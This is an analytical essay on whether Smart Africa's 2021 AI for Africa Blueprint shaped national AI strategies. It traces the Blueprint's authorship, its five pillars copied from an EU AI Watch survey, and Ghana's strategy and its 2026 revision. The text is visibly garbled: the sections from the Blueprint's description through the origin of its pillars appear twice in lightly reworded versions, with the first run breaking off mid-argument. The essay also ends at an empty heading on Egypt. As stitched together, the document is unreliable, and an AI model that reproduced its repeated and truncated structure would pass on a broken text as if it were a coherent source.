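# The influence of Smart Africa's AI Blueprint on national AI strategies in Africa

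## What the Blueprint is and what it asked governments to do

The *Artificial Intelligence for Africa Blueprint* (Sedola, Pescino and Greene, 2021) is a guide for African governments that want to write a national AI strategy, a document that sets out a government's aims and actions for AI. Some countries, including Rwanda, call theirs a policy. Smart Africa, an alliance of African states with private and international partners, published the Blueprint when few governments on the continent had such a document. More governments, including Ghana's, have since produced one, and the African Union (AU) adopted a Continental AI Strategy in 2024. It is hard to tell how much the Blueprint influenced this later work, because Smart Africa can only advise its members and much of the Blueprint's advice also appears elsewhere.

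### An alliance that advises

Smart Africa began with a manifesto that seven heads of state signed in Kigali. Paul Kagame's website (2014) lists Uganda, Kenya, Mali, Burkina Faso and Gabon among the signatories. A Smart Africa slide presentation (2025) dates the mandate to 29 October 2013 and the African Union's endorsement to January 2014. The manifesto has five principles: put information technology at the centre of national development, widen access to it (above all broadband), use it to make government more open and efficient, put the private sector first, and use information technology for sustainable development. The alliance wants to turn Africa into a single digital market by 2030.

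Smart Africa's membership has grown. It had 30 member states in September 2020, according to its Director General (Koné (2020), in *Transforming Africa into a single digital market*), and by November 2025 its board included 42 heads of state, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). President Kagame of Rwanda chairs the board, which also includes an AU commissioner, the head of the International Telecommunication Union, companies and development partners. A secretariat in Kigali runs the daily work.

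Smart Africa convenes its members but has no power over their laws. The German development agency GIZ, which has worked with the alliance for about six years, describes it in *Smart Africa* (2025) as a "political alliance" and an "honest broker" between African states, international partners and the private sector. Each member country leads a project on behalf of the rest (Rwanda has smart cities, Ghana has cross-border payments), and the others may take up the result or ignore it. When Kagame presented four new blueprints to the board, he called them frameworks for the whole continent and asked members to "work hard to spread" them, but he could not order anyone to adopt them (The New Times, *Kagame welcomes Google, WestLink at Smart Africa Alliance*). South Africa, for example, led the AI project. *Adopting artificial intelligence for all citizens* (Chiwewe and Marivate, 2025) credits it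 with an "instrumental" part in developing the Blueprint, yet lists the lack of a comprehensive national AI strategy as the country's overriding challenge.

### Who wrote it, and when

The project grew out of South Africa's year as AU chair. At the 2020 AU summit, President Cyril Ramaphosa called for a unified African approach to AI that would guide member states' policies. Ntshavheni, then South Africa's communications minister, traced the Blueprint to that call in her speech *Artificial intelligence regulation while encouraging innovation*. She expected South Africa to table the draft at the AU. The Blueprint was not the only continental effort even at the start, because the AU's communications ministers had agreed in 2019 to set up a working group on AI.

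Stefano Sedola, Andrea Junior Pescino and Tira Greene, consultants at GFA Consulting, wrote the Blueprint. The German development ministry supported the work through GIZ. Four of the eight editors were South African: Alfred Mashishi, an official, and three academics from the University of Johannesburg. Two others worked for the Smart Africa secretariat and two for FAIR Forward, a GIZ programme that supports AI policy in partner countries. FAIR Forward's role matters when judging the Blueprint's influence, because a country that worked with the programme could have picked up the same ideas without reading the Blueprint.

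The acknowledgements list two other states, Rwanda and Uganda, as contributors, along with the AU, the World Bank, Microsoft, Intel, UN Global Pulse (the UN Secretary-General's data and AI initiative) and others. Ghana is not listed.

The Blueprint's imprint gives only the year 2021. The online library uKESA, which catalogues it under two of its editors as Mashishi and Marwala (2021), *Artificial Intelligence for Africa*, dates it 10 November 2021. That is almost certainly the launch date, because Smart Africa's board met that day and The Diplomatic Insight (2021) quoted Kagame at the meeting on the "new blueprints being launched today", which included South Africa's on AI. The research is much older. Some of the Blueprint's footnotes cite web pages consulted in late February 2020, and another cites a news story from the end of November that year. A draft therefore existed, and people in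 several governments had probably seen parts of it, well before the launch.

### Five pillars and a light hand

In the chapter on designing a strategy, Sedola and colleagues write that "it is not advisable to propose one AI policy solution working for all", because African countries develop along such different paths. They set out five pillars that every strategy should address but leave each government to decide how to combine them, so two neighbouring states could both follow the advice and publish very different strategies.

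The first pillar is human capital, which covers education from primary school to doctoral research. The Blueprint recommends that governments revise school curricula to teach children basic coding, mathematics and logical thinking early. At the research level, it proposes a network of African AI centres of excellence to work on local problems and advise ministries.

The second pillar, from lab to market, aims to turn research into products and public services. To show how far there was to go, the consultants compared the $77 million of venture capital invested in Southern Africa in all of 2017 with the $155 million invested in the United States in a single morning. They recommend creating AI business incubators and accelerators that work closely with leading universities, with public agencies as the first users of the resulting products and services.

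Networking covers partnerships between government, companies and researchers, and a country's ability to attract and keep talent. One recommendation is that African states send more delegates to the international technical committees that set AI standards.

Under infrastructure, the Blueprint covers electricity, broadband and data centres, but it gives more space to data. It recommends that governments treat public data as a public asset for training AI systems and share it, at home and across borders, in a form that developers can use. Where public data is scarce, satellite images and mobile-phone records can fill some of the gap.

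The Blueprint covers regulation, its last pillar, in barely half a page and refers the reader to a separate chapter on governance. That chapter argues that governments should pass binding rules only where a particular concern exists and neither the market nor soft law can deal with it. Soft law includes guidelines, codes of conduct, professional standards and other expectations that a government cannot directly enforce. The Blueprint expects soft law to fill most of the regulatory gap for some years. It reserves binding rules for three matters: copyright and patents, a legal regime that promotes investment and mandates accountability, and unfair competition.

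The Blueprint favours the regulatory sandbox above other policy tools. In a sandbox, a regulator lets start-ups run live trials of a new product under its supervision. The Blueprint reports that Mauritius had already used sandboxes to carry out its AI strategy. It also favours public purchasing as a policy tool, and cites British guidelines on how government departments should buy AI.

In the same chapter, however, Sedola and colleagues warn that too little regulation leaves consumers unprotected. They recommend firmer rules for personal data than for the AI systems that use it. Countries without a data protection law should make one a priority, they write, and the continent should have a common regulation.

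The Blueprint sets no targets, costs or deadlines under any of its five pillars. This makes its advice easy to agree with. It also makes its influence hard to trace, because a government that promises to teach coding and support start-ups may have got those ideas from almost anywhere.

### Three proposals for the continent

Besides advising individual governments, the Blueprint has a chapter on what African states should do together. The first proposal is to shape policy jointly, through a regional coordination mechanism and regular comparison between countries. Smart Africa had already set up a working group in which officials and people from companies, universities and civil society exchanged experience of writing strategies.

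The second is a shared data space. Sedola and colleagues propose a series of conferences and workshops that would end in a document defining AI-ready training data as a public asset, with common technical standards. They also propose incentives, such as tax breaks, for companies to share their data. They acknowledge as a model the data spaces that the European Commission was then planning.

The third and most ambitious proposal is for African states to take an inventory of their computing capacity, then link their national cloud systems into a federated platform where universities, companies and public bodies anywhere on the continent could store data and run models. The chapter gives no budget or timetable for this proposal or for the data space. No single government could carry out these proposals in its own national strategy.

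### Where the pillars come from

The Blueprint's five pillars follow those of an earlier European report. *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* (Van Roy, 2020) surveys AI strategies in the European Union and sorts policies into human capital, "from the lab to the market", networking, infrastructure and regulation. The Blueprint uses the same five categories in the same order. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, published the survey as part of AI Watch, the Commission's AI monitoring service. The Centre's record dates it to 26 February 2020, more than twenty months before the Blueprint's launch.

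The Blueprint defines each pillar in its closing chapter, under "Conclusion 2", and the definitions repeat the AI Watch report almost word for word. The shared headings could be due to chance or a common habit of mind, but the shared wording could not. On the second pillar, Van Roy refers to "testing and experimenting newly developed AI pilots and services". The Blueprint has "testing and experimenting with newly developed AI pilots and services", which adds only the missing "with". On networking, both documents speak of attracting talented people and firms "to the focal country", a researcher's term for whichever country is under study. The term makes sense in a survey that goes through 28 countries one at a time, but very little in a guide that addresses a government directly.

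The consultants may have copied from the report itself or from another AI Watch publication that used the same text, but they did not credit either. Their chapter on strategy design reviews other frameworks by name, including those of the OECD and the World Economic Forum and a European Commission white paper. It does not name AI Watch, the Joint Research Centre or Van Roy, and neither does "Conclusion 2" or the text of any other chapter. The Commission allows anyone to reuse the AI Watch report if they give credit and indicate changes, so copying the passage without credit does not meet those terms.

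I would not make too much of the lapse in manners, were it not that the borrowing changes what the pillars can prove.

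## What the Blueprint is and what it asked governments to do

The *Artificial Intelligence for Africa Blueprint* (Sedola, Pescino and Greene, 2021) is a guide for African governments that want to write a national AI strategy, a document that sets out a government's aims and actions for AI. (Some countries, including Rwanda, call theirs a policy.) Smart Africa, an alliance of African states with private and international partners, published the Blueprint in 2021, when few governments on the continent had such a document. More have followed, including Ghana's, and in 2024 the African Union (AU) adopted a Continental AI Strategy. It is hard to tell how much the Blueprint influenced this later work, because Smart Africa can only advise its members and much of the Blueprint's advice also appears elsewhere.

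### An alliance that advises

Smart Africa began with a manifesto that seven heads of state signed in Kigali. Paul Kagame's website (2014) lists Uganda, Kenya, Mali, Burkina Faso and Gabon among the signatories. A slide presentation by Smart Africa (2025) dates the mandate to 29 October 2013 and the AU's endorsement to January 2014. The manifesto has five principles: put information technology at the centre of national development, widen access to it (above all to broadband), use it to make government more open and efficient, put the private sector first, and use information technology for sustainable development. The alliance wants to turn Africa into a single digital market by 2030.

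Smart Africa's membership has grown. In *Transforming Africa into a single digital market*, the alliance's Director General, Koné (2020), counted 30 member states. By November 2025 the board included 42 heads of state, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). President Kagame of Rwanda chairs the board, which also includes an AU commissioner, the head of the International Telecommunication Union, companies and development partners. A secretariat in Kigali runs the alliance's daily work.

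Smart Africa brings its members together but has no power over their laws. *Smart Africa* (2025), a project factsheet from the German development agency GIZ, calls it a "political alliance" and an "honest broker" between African states, international partners and the private sector. Each member country leads a project for the rest (Rwanda has smart cities, Ghana has cross-border payments), and the others may take up the result or ignore it. When Kagame presented four new blueprints to the board, he called them frameworks for the whole continent and asked members to "work hard to spread" them, according to The New Times' *Kagame welcomes Google, WestLink at Smart Africa Alliance*. Even South Africa, which led the AI project, was slow to act on it. *Adopting artificial intelligence for all citizens* (Chiwewe and Marivate, 2025) credits the country with an "instrumental" part in developing the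 Blueprint, but names the lack of a comprehensive national AI strategy as its overriding challenge.

### Who wrote it, and when

The project grew out of South Africa's year as AU chair. At the 2020 AU summit, President Cyril Ramaphosa called for a unified African approach to AI that would guide member states' policies. In *Artificial intelligence regulation while encouraging innovation*, South Africa's communications minister, Ntshavheni, traced the Blueprint to that call and expected the draft to go before the AU. The Blueprint was not the only continental effort even at the start, since the AU's communications ministers had agreed in 2019 to set up a working group on AI.

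Three consultants at GFA Consulting, Stefano Sedola, Andrea Junior Pescino and Tira Greene, wrote the Blueprint. The German development ministry supported the work through GIZ. Four of the eight editors came from South African institutions: a government official, Alfred Mashishi, and three academics from the University of Johannesburg. Two others worked for the Smart Africa secretariat and two for FAIR Forward, a GIZ programme that supports AI policy in partner countries. FAIR Forward's involvement matters when assessing the Blueprint's influence, because a government that worked with the programme could have picked up the same ideas without reading the Blueprint.

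The acknowledgements list two other states, Rwanda and Uganda, as contributors, along with the AU, the World Bank, Microsoft, Intel, UN Global Pulse (the UN Secretary-General's initiative on data and AI) and others. They do not list Ghana.

The Blueprint's imprint gives only the year 2021. The online library uKESA, which catalogues the document under two of its editors as Mashishi and Marwala (2021), *Artificial Intelligence for Africa*, dates it 10 November 2021. That is almost certainly the launch date, because Smart Africa's board met that day and The Diplomatic Insight (2021) quoted Kagame at the meeting on the "new blueprints being launched today", including South Africa's on AI. The research is much older. Footnotes in the Blueprint cite web pages consulted in late February 2020 and a news story from the end of November 2020. People in several governments had probably seen a draft well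 before the launch.

### Five pillars and a light hand

In the chapter on designing a strategy, Sedola and colleagues write that African countries develop along such different paths that "it is not advisable to propose one AI policy solution working for all". They name five areas that every strategy should address, the five pillars, and let each government decide how to combine them. Neighbouring states could therefore follow this advice faithfully and still publish very different strategies.

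The Blueprint's recommendations on human capital run from primary school to doctoral research. It asks governments to revise school curricula so that children learn basic coding, mathematics and logical thinking early. At the research level, it proposes a network of African AI centres of excellence that would work on local problems and advise ministries.

The "from lab to market" pillar is about turning research into products and public services. To show how much progress was needed, the Blueprint compares the United States, where venture capitalists invested $155 million in a single morning, with Southern Africa, where they invested $77 million in all of 2017. It recommends creating AI business incubators and accelerators that work closely with leading universities, with public agencies as early users of what they produce.

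Networking covers partnerships between government, companies and researchers, as well as a country's ability to attract and keep talent. Under this heading, the Blueprint recommends that African states take a larger part in the international technical committees that set AI standards.

Under infrastructure, the Blueprint covers electricity, broadband and data centres, but it gives more space to data. It recommends that governments treat public data as a public asset for training AI systems and share it, at home and across borders, in a form that developers can use. Where such data are scarce, satellite images and mobile-phone records can fill some of the gap.

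The Blueprint gives regulation barely half a page, then refers the reader to a separate chapter on governance. There it argues that governments should pass binding rules only where a particular concern exists and neither the market nor soft law can deal with it. Soft law means instruments such as guidelines, codes of conduct and professional standards, which set expectations that a government cannot directly enforce. The Blueprint expected soft law to fill most of the regulatory gap for some years. It reserves binding rules for copyright and patents, unfair competition, and a legal regime that promotes investment and mandates accountability.

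The Blueprint's main practical recommendation is the regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets start-ups run live trials of a new product under its supervision. It reports that Mauritius had already used sandboxes to carry out its AI strategy. It also presents public purchasing as a policy tool and cites British guidelines on how government should buy AI.

The same chapter also warns that too little regulation leaves consumers unprotected, which is in tension with its preference for light regulation. Sedola and colleagues favour mostly soft rules for AI systems but firm ones for personal data. They recommend that countries without a data protection law make one a priority and that the continent have a common regulation.

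The Blueprint sets no targets, costs or deadlines under any of its five pillars. Such general advice is easy to agree with, but its influence is hard to trace because a government that promises to teach coding and support start-ups could have got the idea from almost anywhere.

### Three proposals for the continent

Besides advising individual governments, the Blueprint has a chapter on what African states should do together. It recommends that they shape policy jointly, through a regional coordination mechanism and regular comparisons between countries. Smart Africa had already set up a working group in which officials and people from companies, universities and civil society shared their experience of writing AI strategies.

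Sedola and colleagues also recommend that governments build a shared data space. They propose a series of conferences and workshops that would end in a document defining AI-ready training data as a public asset, with common technical standards. They suggest incentives, such as tax breaks, for companies to share their data. They acknowledge as a model the data spaces that the European Commission was then developing.

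Shared computing is the most ambitious proposal. African states would inventory their computing capacity, then link their national clouds into a federated platform where universities, companies and public bodies across the continent could store data and run models. The chapter has no budget or timetable for the platform or the data space, and no government could deliver either through its own national strategy.

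### Where the pillars come from

The Blueprint's five pillars appeared earlier, in the same order, in a European Commission survey of AI strategies in the European Union. *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* (Van Roy, 2020) sorts policies into human capital, "from the lab to the market", networking, infrastructure and regulation. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published the survey as a report of AI Watch, the Commission's AI monitoring service. Its catalogue entry gives the date as 26 February 2020, more than twenty months before the Blueprint's launch.

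Chance or a common way of thinking could explain the shared headings, but not the shared wording. Under "Conclusion 2", in the Blueprint's closing chapter, the definitions of the pillars repeat Van Roy's AI Watch report almost word for word. The report refers to "testing and experimenting newly developed AI pilots and services", and the Blueprint uses the same phrase with "with" added after "experimenting". On networking, both documents refer to attracting talented people and firms "to the focal country", a researcher's term for whichever country is under study. The term makes sense in a survey that covers 28 countries one at a time, but makes little sense in a guide for governments.

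The consultants may have copied the passage from the report itself or from another AI Watch publication with the same text, but they put no credit beside it. Their chapter on strategy design reviews other frameworks by name, including those of the OECD and the World Economic Forum and a European Commission white paper. AI Watch, the Joint Research Centre and Van Roy do not appear in that review, in "Conclusion 2" or in the text of any other chapter. The Commission allows anyone to reuse the AI Watch report if they give credit and indicate changes, so copying without credit does not meet its terms.

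Van Roy wanted a common way to compare what European governments were already doing, and so divided the five AI Watch areas into fourteen smaller ones. The Blueprint turned these categories into a list of what African governments ought to do.

### What would count as evidence of influence

The pillars are therefore limited evidence of the Blueprint's influence. The same five pillars in a national strategy may come from the Blueprint, directly from the AI Watch report, or from a consultant who knew the European material. Other signs of influence vary considerably in strength.

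A later date is the weakest evidence that the Blueprint influenced a national strategy, since every strategy from after November 2021 has one. An earlier start doesn't rule out influence, because drafts of the Blueprint existed before its launch. National work could even have influenced the Blueprint. Sedola and colleagues list Mauritius, Nigeria, Egypt, Rwanda, Ghana and South Africa as countries that had begun work on strategies while the Blueprint was still being prepared, and Rwanda also contributed to the Blueprint.

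Similar content is slightly better evidence of influence, but only where the similarities go beyond what most strategies share. Van Roy fitted policies from Finland to Malta under the five headings, and any AI strategy in the world would probably fit under them too.

If a national AI strategy cites the Blueprint, its drafters knew of it. A mention in a list of continental initiatives may only be a courtesy, but a strategy that credits the Blueprint for its structure or for a particular measure was influenced by it.

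If Smart Africa helped draft a national strategy, the Blueprint could at least have influenced it that way. But Smart Africa often works with others. GIZ describes Senegal's national data strategy, which has 59 measures, as the result of close collaboration between the government, Smart Africa and a GIZ programme on the data economy. It is impossible to tell from that description which ideas came from which partner.

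Distinctive content that appears nowhere else is much stronger evidence. The "focal country" phrase is proof of this kind, and a similar oddity from the Blueprint in a national strategy would show where that passage came from. Each candidate needs to be checked for other possible sources. Data philanthropy, in which companies share their data for public benefit, would be weak evidence if it appeared in Ghana's strategy, although the idea looks distinctive to the Blueprint. The consultants name UN Global Pulse as an example of it and report that Ghana worked with UN Global Pulse on a blueprint for its own strategy, so Ghana could have taken the idea from there.

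The best evidence of the Blueprint's influence is testimony from the people who drafted a national strategy, if they can name what they took from the Blueprint and what they would have written without it. General praise from a sponsor is much weaker evidence. For example, GIZ calls Smart Africa "Africa's Agenda Setter" in a factsheet that also explains what Germany gains from paying for the partnership.

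## The case that the Blueprint shaped national strategies

The Blueprint's sponsors meant it to change national policy. President Ramaphosa wrote in a foreword to the Blueprint (Sedola et al.) that it "would set-up the African member-states towards developing policies, strategies and plans". In a second foreword, Koné listed helping to "shape policies for strong and ethical A.I. across Africa" as its first intended outcome. Both men wrote before any government could have used the finished document, so these were predictions.

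In an April 2025 factsheet, GIZ wrote that Smart Africa "shapes Africa's digital future" and that Germany contributes directly to digital policy through the partnership. GIZ added that years of cooperation with the alliance have brought "privileged access to decision-makers". But these claims are about digital policy in general, and the factsheet's two examples are a data strategy and a training academy, not national AI strategies.

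The Blueprint's influence has better support than its sponsors' praise. Ministries that had never written an AI strategy had good reason to use a free guide written for them and published by an alliance with their own heads of state on its board. African leaders meeting in Kigali in April 2025 still named it alongside the AU's strategy in the preamble to a joint declaration, reproduced in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In Ghana, one of the Blueprint's editors worked on a national strategy that refers to the Blueprint by name.

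### How Ghana wrote its strategy

Ghana's steering committee held its first workshop in March 2022, four months after the Blueprint's launch, to agree on a mission and a vision. More workshops with public bodies followed between May and October, and the project team interviewed about 40 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. The team delivered the strategy in October 2022, according to Penplusbytes (2024), a Ghanaian technology and governance non-profit. In early January 2024, Penplusbytes could not find a copy online, even on the ministry's website. About 17 months after the team delivered the strategy, Penplusbytes noted reports that the Cabinet had still not approved it.

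The *Ghana National AI Strategy* (2023), from the Ministry of Communications and Digitalisation, names three outside supporters: GIZ FAIR Forward, Smart Africa and The Future Society, a non-profit AI policy organisation that ran the process as "knowledge partner". The acknowledgements list five people from FAIR Forward, five from The Future Society and one from Smart Africa, Olivier Gakwaya.

Gakwaya was also one of the Blueprint's eight editors. His presence on the project is the strongest single piece of evidence for influence, because at least one person involved knew the Blueprint thoroughly, but it does not show how much he contributed. Smart Africa had one representative and The Future Society had five, so Smart Africa probably did less of the drafting.

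The drafters mention the Blueprint in the executive summary and in the chapters on context and on sustainable development. They cite it for the general point that AI offers Africa major opportunities, for a list of sectors where AI could be useful, and as a source of "key elements and advice" for national strategies. None of these passages credits the Blueprint with a particular recommendation.

Ghana's original seven target sectors only partly match those in the Blueprint, which covers agriculture, education, health, financial services, energy and transport, and climate change. Ghana's list leaves out education and adds lands and natural resources, and the environment and circular economy. The other five sectors match, but most governments would choose them.

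A footnote in the 2025 edition of Ghana's strategy was most likely copied from the Blueprint. Both documents cite a 2019 paper by Vinuesa and others on AI and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and both put the word "online:" before the same long link to the PDF. The surrounding footnotes in Ghana's strategy follow other styles. The two documents could instead have taken the reference from a third. The footnote is good evidence that someone working on Ghana's strategy read the Blueprint and used its research, but it doesn't show that the Blueprint changed what Ghana decided to do.

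### Ghana's eight pillars and the Blueprint's five

Ghana's strategy states in its executive summary that its eight pillars "overlap" with those in the Blueprint. The table places each of Ghana's pillars under its nearest equivalent, using the 31 recommendations in the original strategy.

| Ghana's pillar | Nearest pillar in the Blueprint | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Expand AI education and training | Human capital | Closely |
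| 2. Empower youth for AI jobs of the future | Human capital | Mostly, but tax incentives for start-ups belong under from lab to market |
| 3. Deepen digital infrastructure and inclusion | Infrastructure | Closely |
| 4. Facilitate data access and governance | Infrastructure and regulation | Split: open data under infrastructure, privacy rules under regulation |
| 5. Coordinate a robust AI ecosystem and community | Networking | Closely |
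| 6. Accelerate AI adoption in key sectors | From lab to market | Mostly, but reviewing copyright and patent law belongs under regulation |
| 7. Invest in applied AI research | From lab to market | Partly, since the Blueprint puts research centres under human capital |
| 8. Promote AI adoption in the public sector | None | Poorly |

The Blueprint encourages public agencies to buy and use AI, but Ghana's strategy gives the public sector its own pillar, with seven recommendations. They include training civil servants to run AI projects, rewarding staff who use AI to improve services, and building a data dashboard for planning and budgeting. Most of these do not clearly fit under any of the Blueprint's five pillars.

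Regulation is a pillar in the Blueprint but not in Ghana's strategy, which spreads the subject across other pillars. The Blueprint advises using soft law except on matters such as personal data and intellectual property, and Ghana's recommendations broadly match this. None of the 31 is for a new AI law. The strategy instead recommends that the government enforce its existing data policies, issue guidance on trustworthy AI, and review copyright and patent law.

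This similarity is more interesting than the pillar headings, but a government with few specialists to police AI could easily have reached the same position without the Blueprint. The 31 recommendations also omit the regulatory sandbox, the Blueprint's preferred tool, which a drafter working from the governance chapter would probably have included.

Ghana's drafters were right to say only that their pillars "overlap" with the Blueprint's five, because overlap doesn't show that either list came from the other. Showing that Ghana derived its pillars from the Blueprint would require evidence that the drafters started from those five and adapted them, or that they would have chosen differently without them. They could equally have written their own list and noticed the resemblance afterwards.

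The drafters' account of their method suggests that they did not derive the strategy from the Blueprint. They say they based their recommendations on an analysis of the strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats in Ghana's AI sector, and that they also compared AI strategies from other countries. The methodology chapter does not mention the Blueprint. Because the five pillars are the AI Watch report's broad categories, even a team that had never seen the Blueprint would almost certainly have produced an overlapping list.

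### The revised strategy

A new government revised Ghana's strategy and extended it to 2035. President John Mahama launched the new version in Accra on 24 April 2026, according to Ghana's Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations (2026). The ministry's *Republic of Ghana National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) keeps both the citations of the Blueprint and the remark about overlapping pillars. The remark is more cautious in the framework chapter, which describes only "several" of the eight pillars as overlapping. Judging by the table, "several" is more accurate.

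The executive summary no longer lists Smart Africa and The Future Society as supporters. It still lists GIZ FAIR Forward, now with the British foreign ministry, Ghana's Data Protection Commission, an AI laboratory at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology and a Ghanaian company, MinoHealth AI Labs. The change may mean little, because the acknowledgements still thank Smart Africa, along with GIZ and the British, for "technical and financial assistance", and the context chapter still lists the alliance among those who made the work possible. At the launch, the minister named GIZ, two UN bodies and the university laboratory as partners, but he was talking about who would help carry out the strategy, so his list has little bearing on who helped write it.

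The revision drew criticism within days. In Business Day Ghana's *Ghana's National AI Strategy Faces Questions Over Consistency, Governance Clarity* (2026), Desmond Israel, an information security consultant, said parts of the strategy looked like a "mechanical revision" of the earlier draft. He objected that some passages still gave 2033 as the end date and that the ministry relied on consultations from 2022 without saying whether it had held new ones.

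The text supports his account. The vision statement is titled "Ghana 2035" but begins "By 2033", and a programme to train a million young people still has a 2033 deadline. The methodology chapter repeats the account of the 2022 workshops and adds a paragraph on UNESCO's ethics recommendation.

Israel was worried about how the government would carry out the strategy, but his criticism also bears on whether the Blueprint influenced it. If officials left old dates in without noticing, they probably left in the references to the Blueprint the same way. The two versions of the strategy should therefore count as one piece of evidence, since the second doesn't show that a new government looked at the Blueprint again and found it useful.

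The ministry's additions moved the strategy further from the Blueprint. The list of recommendations grew from 31 to 73, including one exact duplicate. The government now plans GhanaChat, a language model that would be trained on official data and that every agency would have to use. It also wants ten Ghanaian AI companies worth over a billion dollars each, a private laboratory working on artificial general intelligence, and a trillion tokens (fragments of text) of Ghanaian data by 2030. These ambitions reflect the AI boom that began in late 2022 more than the Blueprint, which was researched in 2020.

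The revised strategy does include sandboxes, but under applied research, as places to experiment. Hector Dotse, a cybersecurity specialist whom Business Day Ghana also quoted, complained that the ministry had not chosen a regulatory model, and listed regulation through sandboxes among the options. Ghana has therefore yet to take a position on the regulatory model, on which the Blueprint has a clear preference.

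### Smart Africa's other channels

Smart Africa may also have influenced national policy through the working group behind the Blueprint. The group chose the Blueprint's priority sectors, and officials in the group could have brought its ideas back to their governments. This is plausible, but such influence would be hard to detect in a published strategy.

GIZ reports that the Smart Africa Digital Academy, the alliance's training programme, has taught over 5,000 people, including policymakers, regulators and entrepreneurs, and has attracted a $20 million grant from the World Bank. The academy teaches AI alongside other subjects, including cybersecurity and data governance, and GIZ does not break the total down by subject or occupation. Ghana's revised strategy lists the academy among the bodies that should help train teachers in AI. This gives Smart Africa a small but concrete role in the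 strategy, although the role has no obvious link to the Blueprint.

Senegal's national data strategy is GIZ's main example of its policy work with Smart Africa. The government launched it as part of its wider digital strategy for 2025, to support innovation and what GIZ calls digital sovereignty. GIZ credits Smart Africa with a "continental mandate and convening power" and itself with "technical expertise", which suggests that the specialist advice came from GIZ. The case shows that Smart Africa can help a government finish a strategy. But it is weak evidence of the Blueprint's influence, because a data strategy covers only part of what the Blueprint recommends, and GIZ does not mention the Blueprint when describing it.

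More recently, Smart Africa has tried to align existing AI strategies with one another. Koné described this work at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in June 2025. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *WS #214 AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025), he said that about 19 African countries had an AI strategy and that Smart Africa's role was to "harmonize those policies". His staff were comparing the strategies with UN recommendations on AI governance, European rules and the AU's strategy. He did not name the Blueprint as a basis for comparison, which is odd if Smart Africa regarded it as the common model.

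Koné added that about 90% of the strategies dealt with the ethical use of AI, inclusion and sustainability. He meant this as encouragement, but it also shows that governments can agree on a lot without copying from any one document.

The comparison was meant to lead to a common model for AI policies, which Smart Africa and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, discussed with African officials in Geneva in July 2025. Carnegie Endowment's *What's Next for Africa's AI Future?* (2025) said a "harmonized AI policy template" was expected to launch at Smart Africa's summit in Conakry, Guinea, that November. A template that ministries could fill in would influence national strategies much more directly than a general guide.

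It is unclear whether Smart Africa ever issued the template. Biometric Update's *Major AI, DPI initiatives to support Africa single digital market unveiled* (2025) covers the summit in some detail, including a new Africa AI Council of seven ministers and eight outside members, a platform to connect start-ups with investors, and a scheme for checking digital identities across borders, but it does not mention the template. *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) relates that Smart Africa's director for AI reported progress on "coordinated policy approaches" in March 2026, after the council met in Barcelona. It does not mention a template either. No published version has come to light, and no state is known to have used one. A draft may be circulating among ministries, but any such draft came too late for the strategies Koné was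 comparing.

### Beyond Ghana

South Africa led the work on the Blueprint, so its own policy should be a good place to look for the Blueprint's influence. At the June 2025 forum, Mlindi Mashologu, a senior official in the communications department, admitted that the country had been "quite behind" but said its policy was in the final stages. Some of what he described fits the Blueprint, such as sandboxes for start-ups. But he also wanted an AI ethics board, a national AI commission and a new AI regulator, a much heavier regulatory structure than the Blueprint recommends. The government published its draft on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it on 26 April, according to *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules* (Whitehead, 2026).

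OECD's *AI governance in Africa* (2026) lists more than a dozen other African countries that adopted strategies after the Blueprint's launch, including Benin and Senegal (2023), Mauritania and Zambia (2024) and Côte d'Ivoire (2025). These five strategies cannot count as evidence for or against the Blueprint's influence until someone checks whether they cite it.

Mauritania's envoy told the June 2025 forum that the country had developed its strategy "with the support of German cooperation", through Germany's development ministry and GIZ. The ministry was hosting the session, so the acknowledgement may have been partly a courtesy. Still, both institutions also backed the Blueprint, so some of its advice could have reached Mauritania through them.

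## The case that other forces mattered more

African governments could have written much the same strategies without the Blueprint. Several had started theirs before Smart Africa published it, and some that finished later had help from FAIR Forward, the German programme that also supported the Blueprint. Governments can now also turn to UNESCO and the African Union, whose guidance carries more official weight than Smart Africa's.

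### Strategies that came first

Mauritius is the clearest case. The OECD dates Mauritius's AI strategy to 2018, three years before the Blueprint's launch, so the Blueprint could have influenced only the update that Mauritius planned for 2026.

Egypt's strategy also came earlier, although sources disagree about the date. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Review of Egypt* refers to a 2019 strategy, while OECD's table of African strategies gives 2020. A UN planning portal lists the *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* under January 2021. In the government's *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Second Edition (2025-2030)*, the president's statement dates the first edition to May 2021, but the opening chapter dates it to 2020.

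These dates probably refer to different stages of the same work. According to the first edition, the *National AI Strategy* (National Council for Artificial Intelligence, 2021), two ministries did the groundwork in 2019 and the first phase started in 2020. The president then launched the document in 2021, which is also the year given by the International Science Council (2026). May 2021 is therefore the best date for the launch, six months before the Blueprint's. Egyptian officials could have seen a draft of the Blueprint by then, but Egypt needed one less than most countries did because it could build on its own ministries' work and had approved a national AI council in November 2019.

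Ideas also passed from governments to the Blueprint. In its chapter on lessons from existing strategies, Sedola and colleagues use Mauritius as an example of a country that wants AI to revive its traditional industries. They draw twice on a 2019 report by a Kenyan government task force on AI and distributed ledgers (the technology behind blockchains). They praise its list of concrete measures, such as a data-sharing framework and broadband for schools and hospitals. They also credit Kenya with the suggestion that governments try regulatory sandboxes, which became the Blueprint's preferred policy tool. A Kenyan official who proposed a sandbox after 2021 could therefore have taken the idea from the task force's report instead of the Blueprint.

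By the time the consultants finished, Tunisia and Uganda had task forces on AI too, and Rwanda had begun consulting on a policy focused on ethics.

A strategy adopted in 2023 or 2024 may have been started before the Blueprint's launch. FAIR Forward's *Lessons Learned* (2026) reports that several countries took three to four years to write, discuss and adopt a strategy. That long process also gave drafters more time to come across the Blueprint, so an early start is evidence against its influence only if they made their main choices before seeing it.

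### Egypt's second edition

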